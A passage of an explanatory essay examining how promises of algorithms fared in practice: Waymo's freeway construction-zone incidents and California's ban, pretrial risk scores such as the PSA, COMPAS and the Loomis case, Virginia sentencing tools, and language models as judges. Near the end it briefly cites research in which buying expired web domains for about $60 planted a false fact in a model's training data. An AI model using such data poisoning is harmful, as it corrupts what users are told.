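Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. It recalled more than 3,800 cars in June (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Several cars had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

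The repair did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, as Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

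On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones where people and heavy equipment were working (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). He said the latest incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

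Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police officers' signals, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. The filings list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. At the end of the month, Waymo still had no lasting repair for closed lanes, so it kept its cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

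The DMV's freeway ban is consistent with Waymo's crash record, which covers only surface streets because the company had too few freeway miles for a comparison. Even a freeway crash rate would not have included these events, since no one was hit. But a car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed could kill several workers, and a regulator who waited for those deaths to appear in the statistics would act too late to prevent them.

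### What the regulators did with the promise

The commission let Cruise and Waymo expand in August 2023, before it had data to compare their cars with human drivers. Given what happened in October, safety alone can't have justified the decision for both companies, but it let Waymo accumulate the miles that now support its case. Waymo still argues against waiting for perfect technology, and its safety page cites RAND's finding that earlier release could prevent more harm.

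The DMV gave the promise less weight. It suspended all of Cruise's driverless operations in 2023, but in 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways while letting its city service continue. Waymo can return to the freeways once it shows that it has corrected the fault. This restriction is easy to reverse and targets the specific hazard, much as Collingridge advised. The department's public explanation did not mention Waymo's lower crash rate, so there is no evidence that the company's record led to gentler treatment. Waymo's hazard was also easier to isolate than Cruise's, because a Cruise car could drag a trapped pedestrian on any street.

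The two companies also differed in how honest they were with regulators. A regulator who sees the full video of a crash can ask for a specific repair and judge how much driving to allow in the meantime. Once the DMV believed that Cruise had withheld the worst part of the video, it had reason to doubt everything else the company said, including its safety statistics. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, it might still have lost its permits temporarily, but it would have had a better chance of getting them back.

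Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies the federal reports behind its crash counts, so IIHS could challenge its method and reach its own result. IIHS also counted 41 reportable crashes by Cruise's driverless cars, but could not calculate a rate because Cruise had not released suitable mileage figures. Without those figures, nobody can now check Cruise's 92% claim in the same way.

Federal rules still don't require companies to publish their mileage. Companies with good records have more reason to publish it than companies with bad ones, so Waymo's results can't be taken as typical of driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and place, and to say whether a person was supervising. They also want standard descriptions of damage and injuries, and a ban on blacking out whole crash descriptions. Three researchers could read 736 descriptions by hand,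 but that will become harder if Waymo expands its fleet to 20,000 cars, as it reportedly plans to do.

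## Algorithms for bail decisions

Software in American criminal courts only advises a judge, who is free to ignore it, whereas Waymo's software drives the car by itself. Courts use it most widely soon after an arrest, when a judge decides what happens to a defendant until the case ends. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, set money bail, or order detention. Defendants who can't pay bail stay in jail though they haven't been convicted, and some lose their jobs. Defendants who are released may miss court or commit a new crime.

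A risk score is a numerical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Supporters argued that judges predict this poorly and that money bail makes release depend on wealth. With better predictions, they said, courts could release more low-risk people and detain the few dangerous ones, reducing both jailing and crime. They also expected a formula that didn't use race to narrow racial disparities.

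### The Public Safety Assessment

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American philanthropy, developed the best-known tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses nine factors, mostly prior convictions and missed court dates, along with the defendant's age. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Each court system then uses its own table to turn the scores into a recommendation.

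Judges in all 120 Kentucky counties began using the PSA on 1 July 2013. A year later, the Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) announced that Kentucky had cut crime among released defendants by "close to 15%" while releasing more of them. The share of defendants released had risen from 68% to 70%, and the share of released defendants who were arrested again had fallen from 10% to 8.5%.

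The foundation had compared six months with the previous four years, so anything else that changed in Kentucky could have affected the result. Some of the recent cases were still open, so those defendants could still be arrested. The foundation acknowledged in a footnote that the final reduction might be only 10%. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied Kentucky's courts, later reported that the foundation had withdrawn the document and that the final rearrest rate was about 11%, slightly higher than before the PSA.

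The foundation also called the tool "racially neutral" because Black and white defendants in the same risk category missed court or were rearrested at nearly the same rate. This is useful because a score then predicts about the same thing for both groups, but the tool can still recommend detention more often for one group than the other. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, Black defendants will have longer records and therefore higher scores. A later dispute over COMPAS, another risk tool, made the conflict between such measures of fairness famous.

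Even so, risk tools spread quickly. Advancing Pretrial, an organisation that promotes the PSA, cites a 2019 survey in its *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) in which close to two-thirds of jurisdictions used one. In 2017 alone, 14 states passed laws that introduced such tools, regulated them or called for local ones.

### A simulation with New York's defendants

The strongest academic support came from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained an algorithm on the records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and tested it on cases excluded from the training data. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court.

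Finding risky people among released defendants is fairly easy. Showing that an algorithm would choose better overall is harder, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. Released defendants with the same records are an imperfect guide. A judge may have freed one man because his family came to the hearing and detained another with the same record because he had threatened a witness.

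Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. The city assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. The algorithm can pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. If only 12 of the remaining 80 missed court, the algorithm does better than the stricter judge at the same release rate, and the researchers know what happened to every person in the comparison. In the real data, the second most lenient group of judges had about 10% less failure to appear than the most lenient group. An algorithm that detained the same number of extra people would have reduced it by about 20%.

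This method only works for detaining more people than the most lenient judges did. To estimate the effect of replacing all the judges' decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues had to infer detained defendants' outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. That simulation produced the well-known results of up to 24.7% less crime with no more people in jail, or up to 41.9% fewer people in jail with no more crime.

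The two numbers are alternatives, so a city could not achieve both in full. In the headline figures, "crime" means missed court dates, because under New York law, judges were to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The simulation also found reductions in rearrests. Readers could easily miss this definition of crime. The American Conservative, for example, wrote that the city could "reduce the crimes these people commit by a quarter".

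Without a racial constraint, the algorithm slightly raised the combined Black and Hispanic share of the jail population. When Kleinberg and colleagues required the same release rate for every race, missed court dates still fell by about 23%. This is good evidence that outcomes can be made fairer without losing much accuracy, but a court would have to choose to impose the requirement.

The judges may only appear to make mistakes because they know things the data leave out, or because they care about something besides the risk of missed court dates, such as a defendant's children. A report from the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalysed the New York data to test whether any mixture of preferences and hidden information could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions. According to Courthouse News, the economist Ashesh Rambachan found that none could for at least 20% of judges.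 The share of judges who predict badly may be higher, because the test only identifies those whose choices nothing else can explain. But the finding doesn't show that judges in general predict badly.

### What changes when judges can say no

Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a court in which the algorithm decides bail. Real courts have instead given judges scores as advice, so the result depends on which advice they follow.

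Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 people whom judges would have detained, and detaining 100 whom they would have released. If judges follow all the advice, the number in jail stays the same and fewer defendants get into trouble. If they accept every recommendation to detain but only 20 of those to release, the jail holds 80 more people. Even a tool that predicts perfectly could therefore increase jailing. Judges have some reason to favor the recommendations to detain, because the public hears about a released defendant who commits a murder but rarely about a detained one who would have been harmless.

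### Kentucky's 37 points and four points

Kentucky has the longest record of how judges use risk scores. A 2011 law, passed two years before the state adopted the PSA, required judges to consider an older risk score. It also required them to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail or give a reason for not doing so.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that release of these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but the actual increase was four points. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 points at first, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). The effect on actual release was probably smaller than the effect on bail because some defendants would have paid bail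 if it had been required.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose somewhat after the Kentucky law. Releasing more people usually has this effect, and a state may reasonably accept it in return for less jailing. But the law did not deliver the promise that better predictions would avoid this trade-off.

### Why the same score helped white defendants more

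Judges in Kentucky already received risk scores before June 2011. The law added the explicit recommendation, and Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the scores. She compared the change in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with the change for high-risk defendants, who did not.

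The share of decisions without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points for the first group, or about half. Another version of the paper reports a 30–40% increase for borderline cases. The scores had not changed, so judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges, because those who followed the official advice could share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a violent crime.

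White defendants gained more from the recommendation than Black defendants with the same scores. Albright attributes this mainly to differences between judges, because those who handled more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. Such differences can widen the racial gap even if every judge treats both races alike.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Rise in lenient decisions |
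|---|---|---|---|
| Rural county | 90 | 10 | 20 points |
| City | 50 | 50 | 5 points |
| Average rise for white defendants | | | 14.6 points |
| Average rise for Black defendants | | | 7.5 points |

Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends in different regions. Her finding is fairly consistent with Albright's, since both point to geography and Albright measured bail decisions rather than time in jail. Neither finding supports the hope that a common score would bring equal treatment. A state that wanted equal treatment would have to find out why city judges rejected the advice.

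### Are judges right to overrule the score?

Overruling a score makes sense if the judge knows something important that it leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city that had built its own tool. Judges saw two scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation, and facts the algorithm did not use, including details of the charges and the defendant's race. By law they could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again.

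Judges departed from the advice often, and in both directions. Between October 2016 and March 2020 they overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The tool recommended release in about 84% of cases, so the two kinds of override were about equally common. A judge may overrule the tool simply because she prefers to release more people, or fewer, which is no error of prediction. So Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

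cost of overruling = misconduct rate under the judge − misconduct rate if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release.

On average, for every 1,000 people released, about 24 more missed court or were arrested than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding it at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They used the recorded facts in much the same way as their colleagues, so their advantage seems to have come from information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they became stricter with unrelated, low-risk defendants after hearing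 the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

These results are the best evidence in the field for letting an algorithm decide, but they depend on estimating what detained people would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this by comparing judges who had received similar cases by chance. Without that comparison, the data would be consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. Their conclusions held when they changed the estimation method and when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests.

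A court could act on the findings without removing judges by telling each judge how past overrides had turned out, or by requiring a written reason that a colleague reviews. Public pressure seems to be a poor substitute for these measures. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote, then went back to normal, with little change in misconduct.

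### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of the PSA, in Dane County, Wisconsin. For 30 months from 2017 to 2019, judges at first hearings received the PSA report in only some cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and that the number determined whether the judge saw the report. The two groups of defendants should therefore have been alike except for the report.

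Giving judges the PSA had a negligible average effect on their decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). It made them more lenient towards women and barely changed how they treated men, although the PSA doesn't use gender. Because an average close to zero may hide both better and worse decisions, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) tested whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. It counted two kinds of mistake: requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble, and releasing without cash bail people who would not have. It found no improvement from showing judges the PSA. Following the PSA's recommendations automatically would have led to worse decisions than letting judges decide without it.

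This seems to contradict the mid-Atlantic study, where the algorithm beat most judges. The two places had different tools and judges, and the researchers scored decisions differently. Angelova and colleagues held the number of releases fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked people. The Dane County analysis also penalised the PSA's recommendations for being too strict. Local officials set the cut-off, and they can choose it badly even when the tool ranks defendants well.

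Dane County is only one site in a series of trials, and one county is a narrow basis for a national conclusion. In Utah, researchers randomised the PSA in four counties where judges make the first decision online, from paperwork alone. *Triage Score* (2026) uses the Utah data to develop a different kind of instrument, based on how a defendant would behave under each decision the judge could make. That is closer to what a judge needs to know, because a person who will miss court with or without bail has a high risk score even though setting bail would not make them attend.

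Risk scores have changed outcomes in at least one place. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (2025) compares people booked into jail just before and just after a large Texas county introduced the scores. More defendants were released without money bail and fewer stayed in detention, especially among the poor. Violent rearrests did not rise, though non-violent ones may have risen slightly. As in Kentucky, the scores did more to increase release than to improve safety.

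### New Jersey's emptier jails

Supporters of risk tools most often point to New Jersey. On 1 January 2017 the state almost stopped using money bail and began scoring defendants with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Its courts reported that the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell 44%, from 8,899 at the end of 2015 to 4,995 at the end of 2018.

New Jersey's courts reported that 26.9% of defendants released in 2017 faced new charges before their cases ended, compared with 24.2% in 2014, and that attendance at court fell from 92.7% to 89.4%. The courts considered these differences small. New Jersey held far fewer people with little change in new charges or missed court dates, which many would call a success, but it did not achieve the reduction in crime that the Arnold Foundation had reported in Kentucky.

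Racial disparities barely changed. Black people made up 54% of the jail population in both 2012 and 2018. The total had shrunk so much that about 3,000 fewer Black people were in jail on a given day, but a "racially neutral" tool might have been expected to change their share.

It is very hard to say how much of this the PSA caused. The same reform let judges detain dangerous defendants without bail, set deadlines for trials, and created a service to supervise people on release. All of these changes started statewide on the same day, so no county had the others without the tool. About 44% of the fall in the pretrial jail population also came before that day, as police and courts prepared for the new law. A state could learn more by withholding the score in randomly chosen cases, as Dane County did, while applying the rest of the reform to everyone.

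### California's voters and a change of mind

California tried to go as far as New Jersey. In August 2018 Governor Jerry Brown signed Senate Bill 10, which would have abolished money bail and required courts to sort defendants by risk. Bail companies, which would have lost their business, collected enough signatures to suspend the law and put it to a referendum. In November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law.

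Some civil rights groups opposed the law too. Human Rights Watch objected that risk tools would carry over the bias in arrest records and that the law would give judges wide powers to detain people. Voters had to accept or reject the tool, the new detention powers and the end of money bail together, so the result doesn't show what they thought of algorithms alone.

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had recommended risk tools for years, reversed its position in February 2020. It said the tools could not be part of a fair pretrial system because their data reflected racial inequality in policing and courts. This objection doesn't show that judges working without the tools are less biased, and Kleinberg's simulation suggests that a designer can correct for some of the inequality. But the reversal was significant because the institute had more reason than most to defend the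 tools.

### Did the predictions persuade lawmakers?

Kleinberg and colleagues circulated their results in early 2017, too late to influence Kentucky's 2011 law, its adoption of the PSA in 2013 or New Jersey's reform, which the governor signed in August 2014. The Arnold Foundation's claim about Kentucky appeared a month before the governor signed. New Jersey's committee on criminal justice had already recommended risk assessment in March of that year, so the claim can at most have strengthened a decision already under way.

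Bail laws in Kentucky and New Jersey both rest on the idea that officials can measure risk well enough to release more people safely. Lawmakers also had reasons that didn't depend on any algorithm's accuracy, including the cost of jails and the unfairness of holding people because they are poor. In California, where the simulation was available in time for the debate over Senate Bill 10, the main public argument for the bill was that money bail is unfair.

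The clearest link is a new release assessment that New York City courts began using in 2019. The University of Chicago Crime Lab, directed by Kleinberg's co-author Jens Ludwig, helped the city build it. The assessment predicts whether a defendant will return to court, as the simulated algorithm did, and leaves the decision to the judge.

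## Risk scores in criminal sentencing

A bail decision mostly depends on what a defendant might do before trial. A sentence is also meant to punish what the offender has already done, and judges may use it to deter other people or help the offender reform, so a risk score is relevant to only part of the decision. Supporters still expected scores to make sentences more consistent, less biased and less harsh.

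Senior judges and lawyers were among the early supporters of risk scores. In a 2007 resolution cited in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the chief justices of the American states committed themselves to sentencing policies "based on the best research evidence". The American Bar Association, also cited in *Loomis*, urged states to adopt risk tools, partly because locking up low-risk offenders with high-risk ones could make the low-risk offenders more likely to reoffend. In 2011, Jordan Hyatt, Mark Bergstrom and Steven Chanenson argued for the tools in the article *Follow the Evidence*. A later law review article, *Young and Dangerous*, predicts "huge advances toward a more effective, accurate, and equal criminal justice system" if the tools are accurate and judges use them correctly, but calls these "two big ifs".

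Northpointe, the company behind the best-known tool, designed its software for the more modest purpose of helping prison and probation officials place offenders and plan their treatment. After judges also began using the scores, the company, now called equivant, welcomed a ruling that allowed the scores to "aid judges with sentencing decisions" (equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*). By 2023, courts in 27 states used some form of risk score at sentencing, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023).

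### COMPAS and the case of Eric Loomis

Northpointe's tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). According to the news organisation ProPublica, it uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of misconduct before trial, of committing any new crime and of committing a violent one. Each score is based on how people with similar histories behaved, but Northpointe keeps the formula secret.

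In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The report containing the scores included a warning not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

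Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS should not take gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in July 2016, finding that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court allowed judges to consider the scores but not to use them to set a sentence's severity, and told them to explain what else supported their decision (MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016)).

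The court also required a written warning with every set of scores. The warning had to state that:

- the maker treats the method of weighing the answers as a trade secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular people who will reoffend;
- nobody had yet completed a study checking COMPAS on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies had questioned whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often;
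- officials must keep checking and adjusting the tool as populations change.

*Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that neither Loomis nor the trial court had seen how the risk scores were calculated. Warning a judge that a score may be wrong doesn't make up for this, because the judge still doesn't know how far to discount it. Loomis's report carried a warning, and the judge cited the scores anyway. Even where the formula is public, many judges don't know it well. In a survey in Virginia, only 29% of judges called themselves "very familiar" with their state's tool (Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018)).

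The promise of future improvements was also one reason for the ruling. The judges opened with the hopes of the chief justices and the bar association, and wrote that their own concerns "may very well be alleviated in the future" by better research and tools. They also imposed limits and relied on the trial judge's other grounds, but they allowed the scores before anyone had validated COMPAS in Wisconsin.

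### ProPublica's error rates and the maker's reply

The court cited an investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, that ProPublica had published two months before the ruling. Its reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts both medium and high scores as "higher risk" and defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years.

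| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, labelled higher risk (false positives) | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, labelled low risk (false negatives) | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Labelled higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

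The maker, equivant, called this a "false conclusion of racial bias" in its *Response to ProPublica*, and objected that ProPublica's measures ignored the different rates at which the two groups reoffended. It preferred to test whether a given label predicts the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. The last row of the table supports the company, because Black and white defendants labeled higher-risk reoffended at similar rates.

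ProPublica's data also contained an error. Its reporters dropped people they had not yet followed for two years, unless those people had already reoffended. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The correction lowers the share of labelled people who reoffended but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. More importantly, the defendants were awaiting trial in Florida, so the figures don't show how COMPAS performed on convicted people in Wisconsin, or whether judges there gave Black offenders longer sentences because of it.

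### Why both sides could be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that the two standards of fairness conflict. For any group of people, let

- p be the share who reoffend;
- PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend;
- FNR, the false negative rate, be the share of reoffenders whom the tool labelled low risk;
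- FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had labelled high risk.

Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The formula follows from counting people. The tool correctly labels p × (1 − FNR) of the group as high risk. For each of these people, it wrongly labels (1 − PPV) / PPV others as high risk. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly labelled share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p gives the wrongly labelled share of those who did not reoffend.

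Suppose a tool works equally well for two groups, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35, but half of the first group reoffends and 40% of the second does. The false positive rates are

first group: (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.65 ≈ 43%

second group: (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.65 ≈ 29%.

With 1,000 people in each group, the tool wrongly labels as high risk 217 of the 500 people in the first group who do not reoffend (43%), and 173 of the 600 in the second (29%). A designer could lower the first group's rate to 29% and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 57% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never labels anyone high risk by mistake.

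In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS's overall positive predictive value and false negative rate had applied to each group, the false positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The different reoffending rates can therefore account for roughly three-quarters of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found. The rest arises because COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders.

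Someone who would never reoffend has good reason to care about the false positive rate, because it measures the risk of being punished for a crime that will not happen. A judge needs equal predictive value, or the same score would mean different things for different defendants. A wrong label that adds two years in prison does much more harm than one that leads to an offer of drug treatment, so a court has more reason to insist on a low false positive rate when it uses scores to lengthen sentences.

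Neither measure corrects for biased policing, which can inflate Black people's recorded reoffending as well as their scores.

By the same arithmetic, judges who picked out future offenders equally well in both groups would have unequal false positive rates. ProPublica did not measure judges' errors, so its figures can't show whether COMPAS was more or less biased than the people it advised.

### Untrained people against COMPAS

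Julia Dressel and Hany Farid provided one human baseline in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They recruited people online to predict whether defendants from Broward County would reoffend within two years. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, which gave their age, sex, charge and criminal record but not their race.

Individuals were right about 62% of the time on average. When Dressel and Farid took the majority view of 20 people on each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%, slightly better than the 65% COMPAS achieved. The majority view also had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants (37%) than for white ones (27%), although nobody had seen the defendants' race. The rates for COMPAS were 40% and 25%. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

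This result counts against paying for a secret formula with 137 inputs, but it doesn't show that people generally predict as well as software. The participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which a judge seldom does. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants received no feedback. The participants weren't judges, so we still lack a comparison between COMPAS scores and sentencing judges' own predictions.

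### What Virginia's judges did with the scores

Virginia provides the best evidence of what happens after judges receive risk scores. The Model Penal Code, an influential set of proposals for American criminal law, called the state the "leading innovator" in using scores to keep people out of prison (*Assessing Risk*). In 1994 Virginia's legislature abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and chose risk assessment as the method. This is strong evidence that the promise influenced lawmakers, and unlike most such promises, it included a numerical target.

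Virginia introduced its risk assessment tool for nonviolent offenders statewide in July 2002. The tool covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. Officials added up points for factors such as age, sex, employment, marital status and previous convictions. If an offender scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the front of the file recommended an alternative punishment, but the judge could ignore the recommendation.

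One of the two main analyses in Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) compared offenders just below the cut-off for a diversion recommendation with those just above it, who were otherwise very similar. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges paid attention to the scores, but they diverted fewer than half of those the tool recommended for diversion.

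Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing how sentences changed after July 2002 for eligible offenders and for offenders the tool did not cover. They found no detectable change in the share of eligible offenders who went to jail or prison, because harsher sentences for people with high scores offset leniency towards those with low scores.

Reoffending didn't fall either. Before judges had the scores, about 12% of eligible offenders received a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing. The estimates in the online appendix imply that any reduction was probably smaller than 0.3 percentage points. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

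Age explains part of the disappointment. The tool gave young people higher scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally been more lenient with them because they consider them less to blame. Relative to older offenders, the scores raised the chance of jail or prison for those under 23 by four percentage points and lengthened their sentences by 12%. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that these increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation.

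A judge can know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence is undeserved. Someone who judges sentences only by how well they prevent crime would call this leniency a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that simulations of bail decisions also overstated the gains from algorithms by counting some deliberate mercy as bad prediction.

The tool's predictions were also weak. Given one randomly chosen offender who reoffended and one who did not, it gave the reoffender the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more information, including race, and reached only 59%. These figures are low partly because everyone in the sample had committed similar, fairly minor offences.

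Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out that Black offenders' sentences became moderately longer. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black offenders had higher scores on average, and judges more often overlooked a high score when the offender was white. Among offenders with the same score, recommended sentence and judge, Black offenders' sentences were about 12% longer.

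A second Virginia tool, for sex offenders, could raise the maximum recommended sentence by up to 300% but could not lower it. In *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, Stevenson and Doleac report that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply, as the tool's designers intended, but sentences for rape fell. In their 2019 paper, they suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient, much as the official recommendation may have done in Kentucky's bail courts.

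Judges' freedom to disagree with the tool limited its benefits as well as its harms. In the journal version of the nonviolent study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, imprisonment would have fallen, as the legislature wanted, but young defendants would have received longer sentences.

### Language models as judges

Supporters of risk scores wanted to improve one prediction within a judge's decision. Some researchers now ask whether a large language model could make the whole decision.

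In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated on OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each participant decided an invented appeal in a war crimes case, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it. Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions, but precedent did not. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had done, and Posner and Saran could not make it decide like the judges by changing its instructions.

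Anyone who thinks judges should apply the law regardless of the defendant will prefer GPT-4o's pattern. Others will reply that rules produce unjust results in unusual cases and that sympathy helps judges notice them. A *Washington Post* column remarked that the result might show either the judges' fallibility or their wisdom (University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*). Posner and Saran favour the second view. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they conclude that AI should support judges rather than try to replicate them. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and may behave differently, but better performance would not settle what judges ought to do.

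*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did, and suggests that well-instructed models can therefore sentence "more accurately" than people. The finding is good evidence of consistency, one of the original promises of risk scores, but poor evidence of accuracy. Suppose five judges impose 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 years for the same crime, and a model proposes 5.5. The model is half a year from the average of 5, while the judges are two years from it on average. But if the just sentence is 3 years, three of the five judges are closer to it than the model is. An average also preserves any bias the judges share, such as the longer sentences for Black offenders in Virginia.

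Pruss and Allen's *Against AI Jurisprudence* criticises the related promise that language models can make judges more objective by supplying evidence of what legal words ordinarily mean. That evidence may be easy to corrupt. A speaker at a Harvard Law School panel cited research in which buying expired web domains for as little as $60 was enough to plant a false fact in a model's training data.

In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, the legal writer David Lat proposes a cautious trial in which AI decides minor cases when everyone involved agrees. He says he would have accepted a "judge-bot" for his own traffic ticket. Courts could correct mistakes in such cases fairly easily, but the trial would provide little evidence about using AI for prison sentences. People who volunteer for an AI judge may also have unusually simple cases.

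### The European Union's rules for AI in courts

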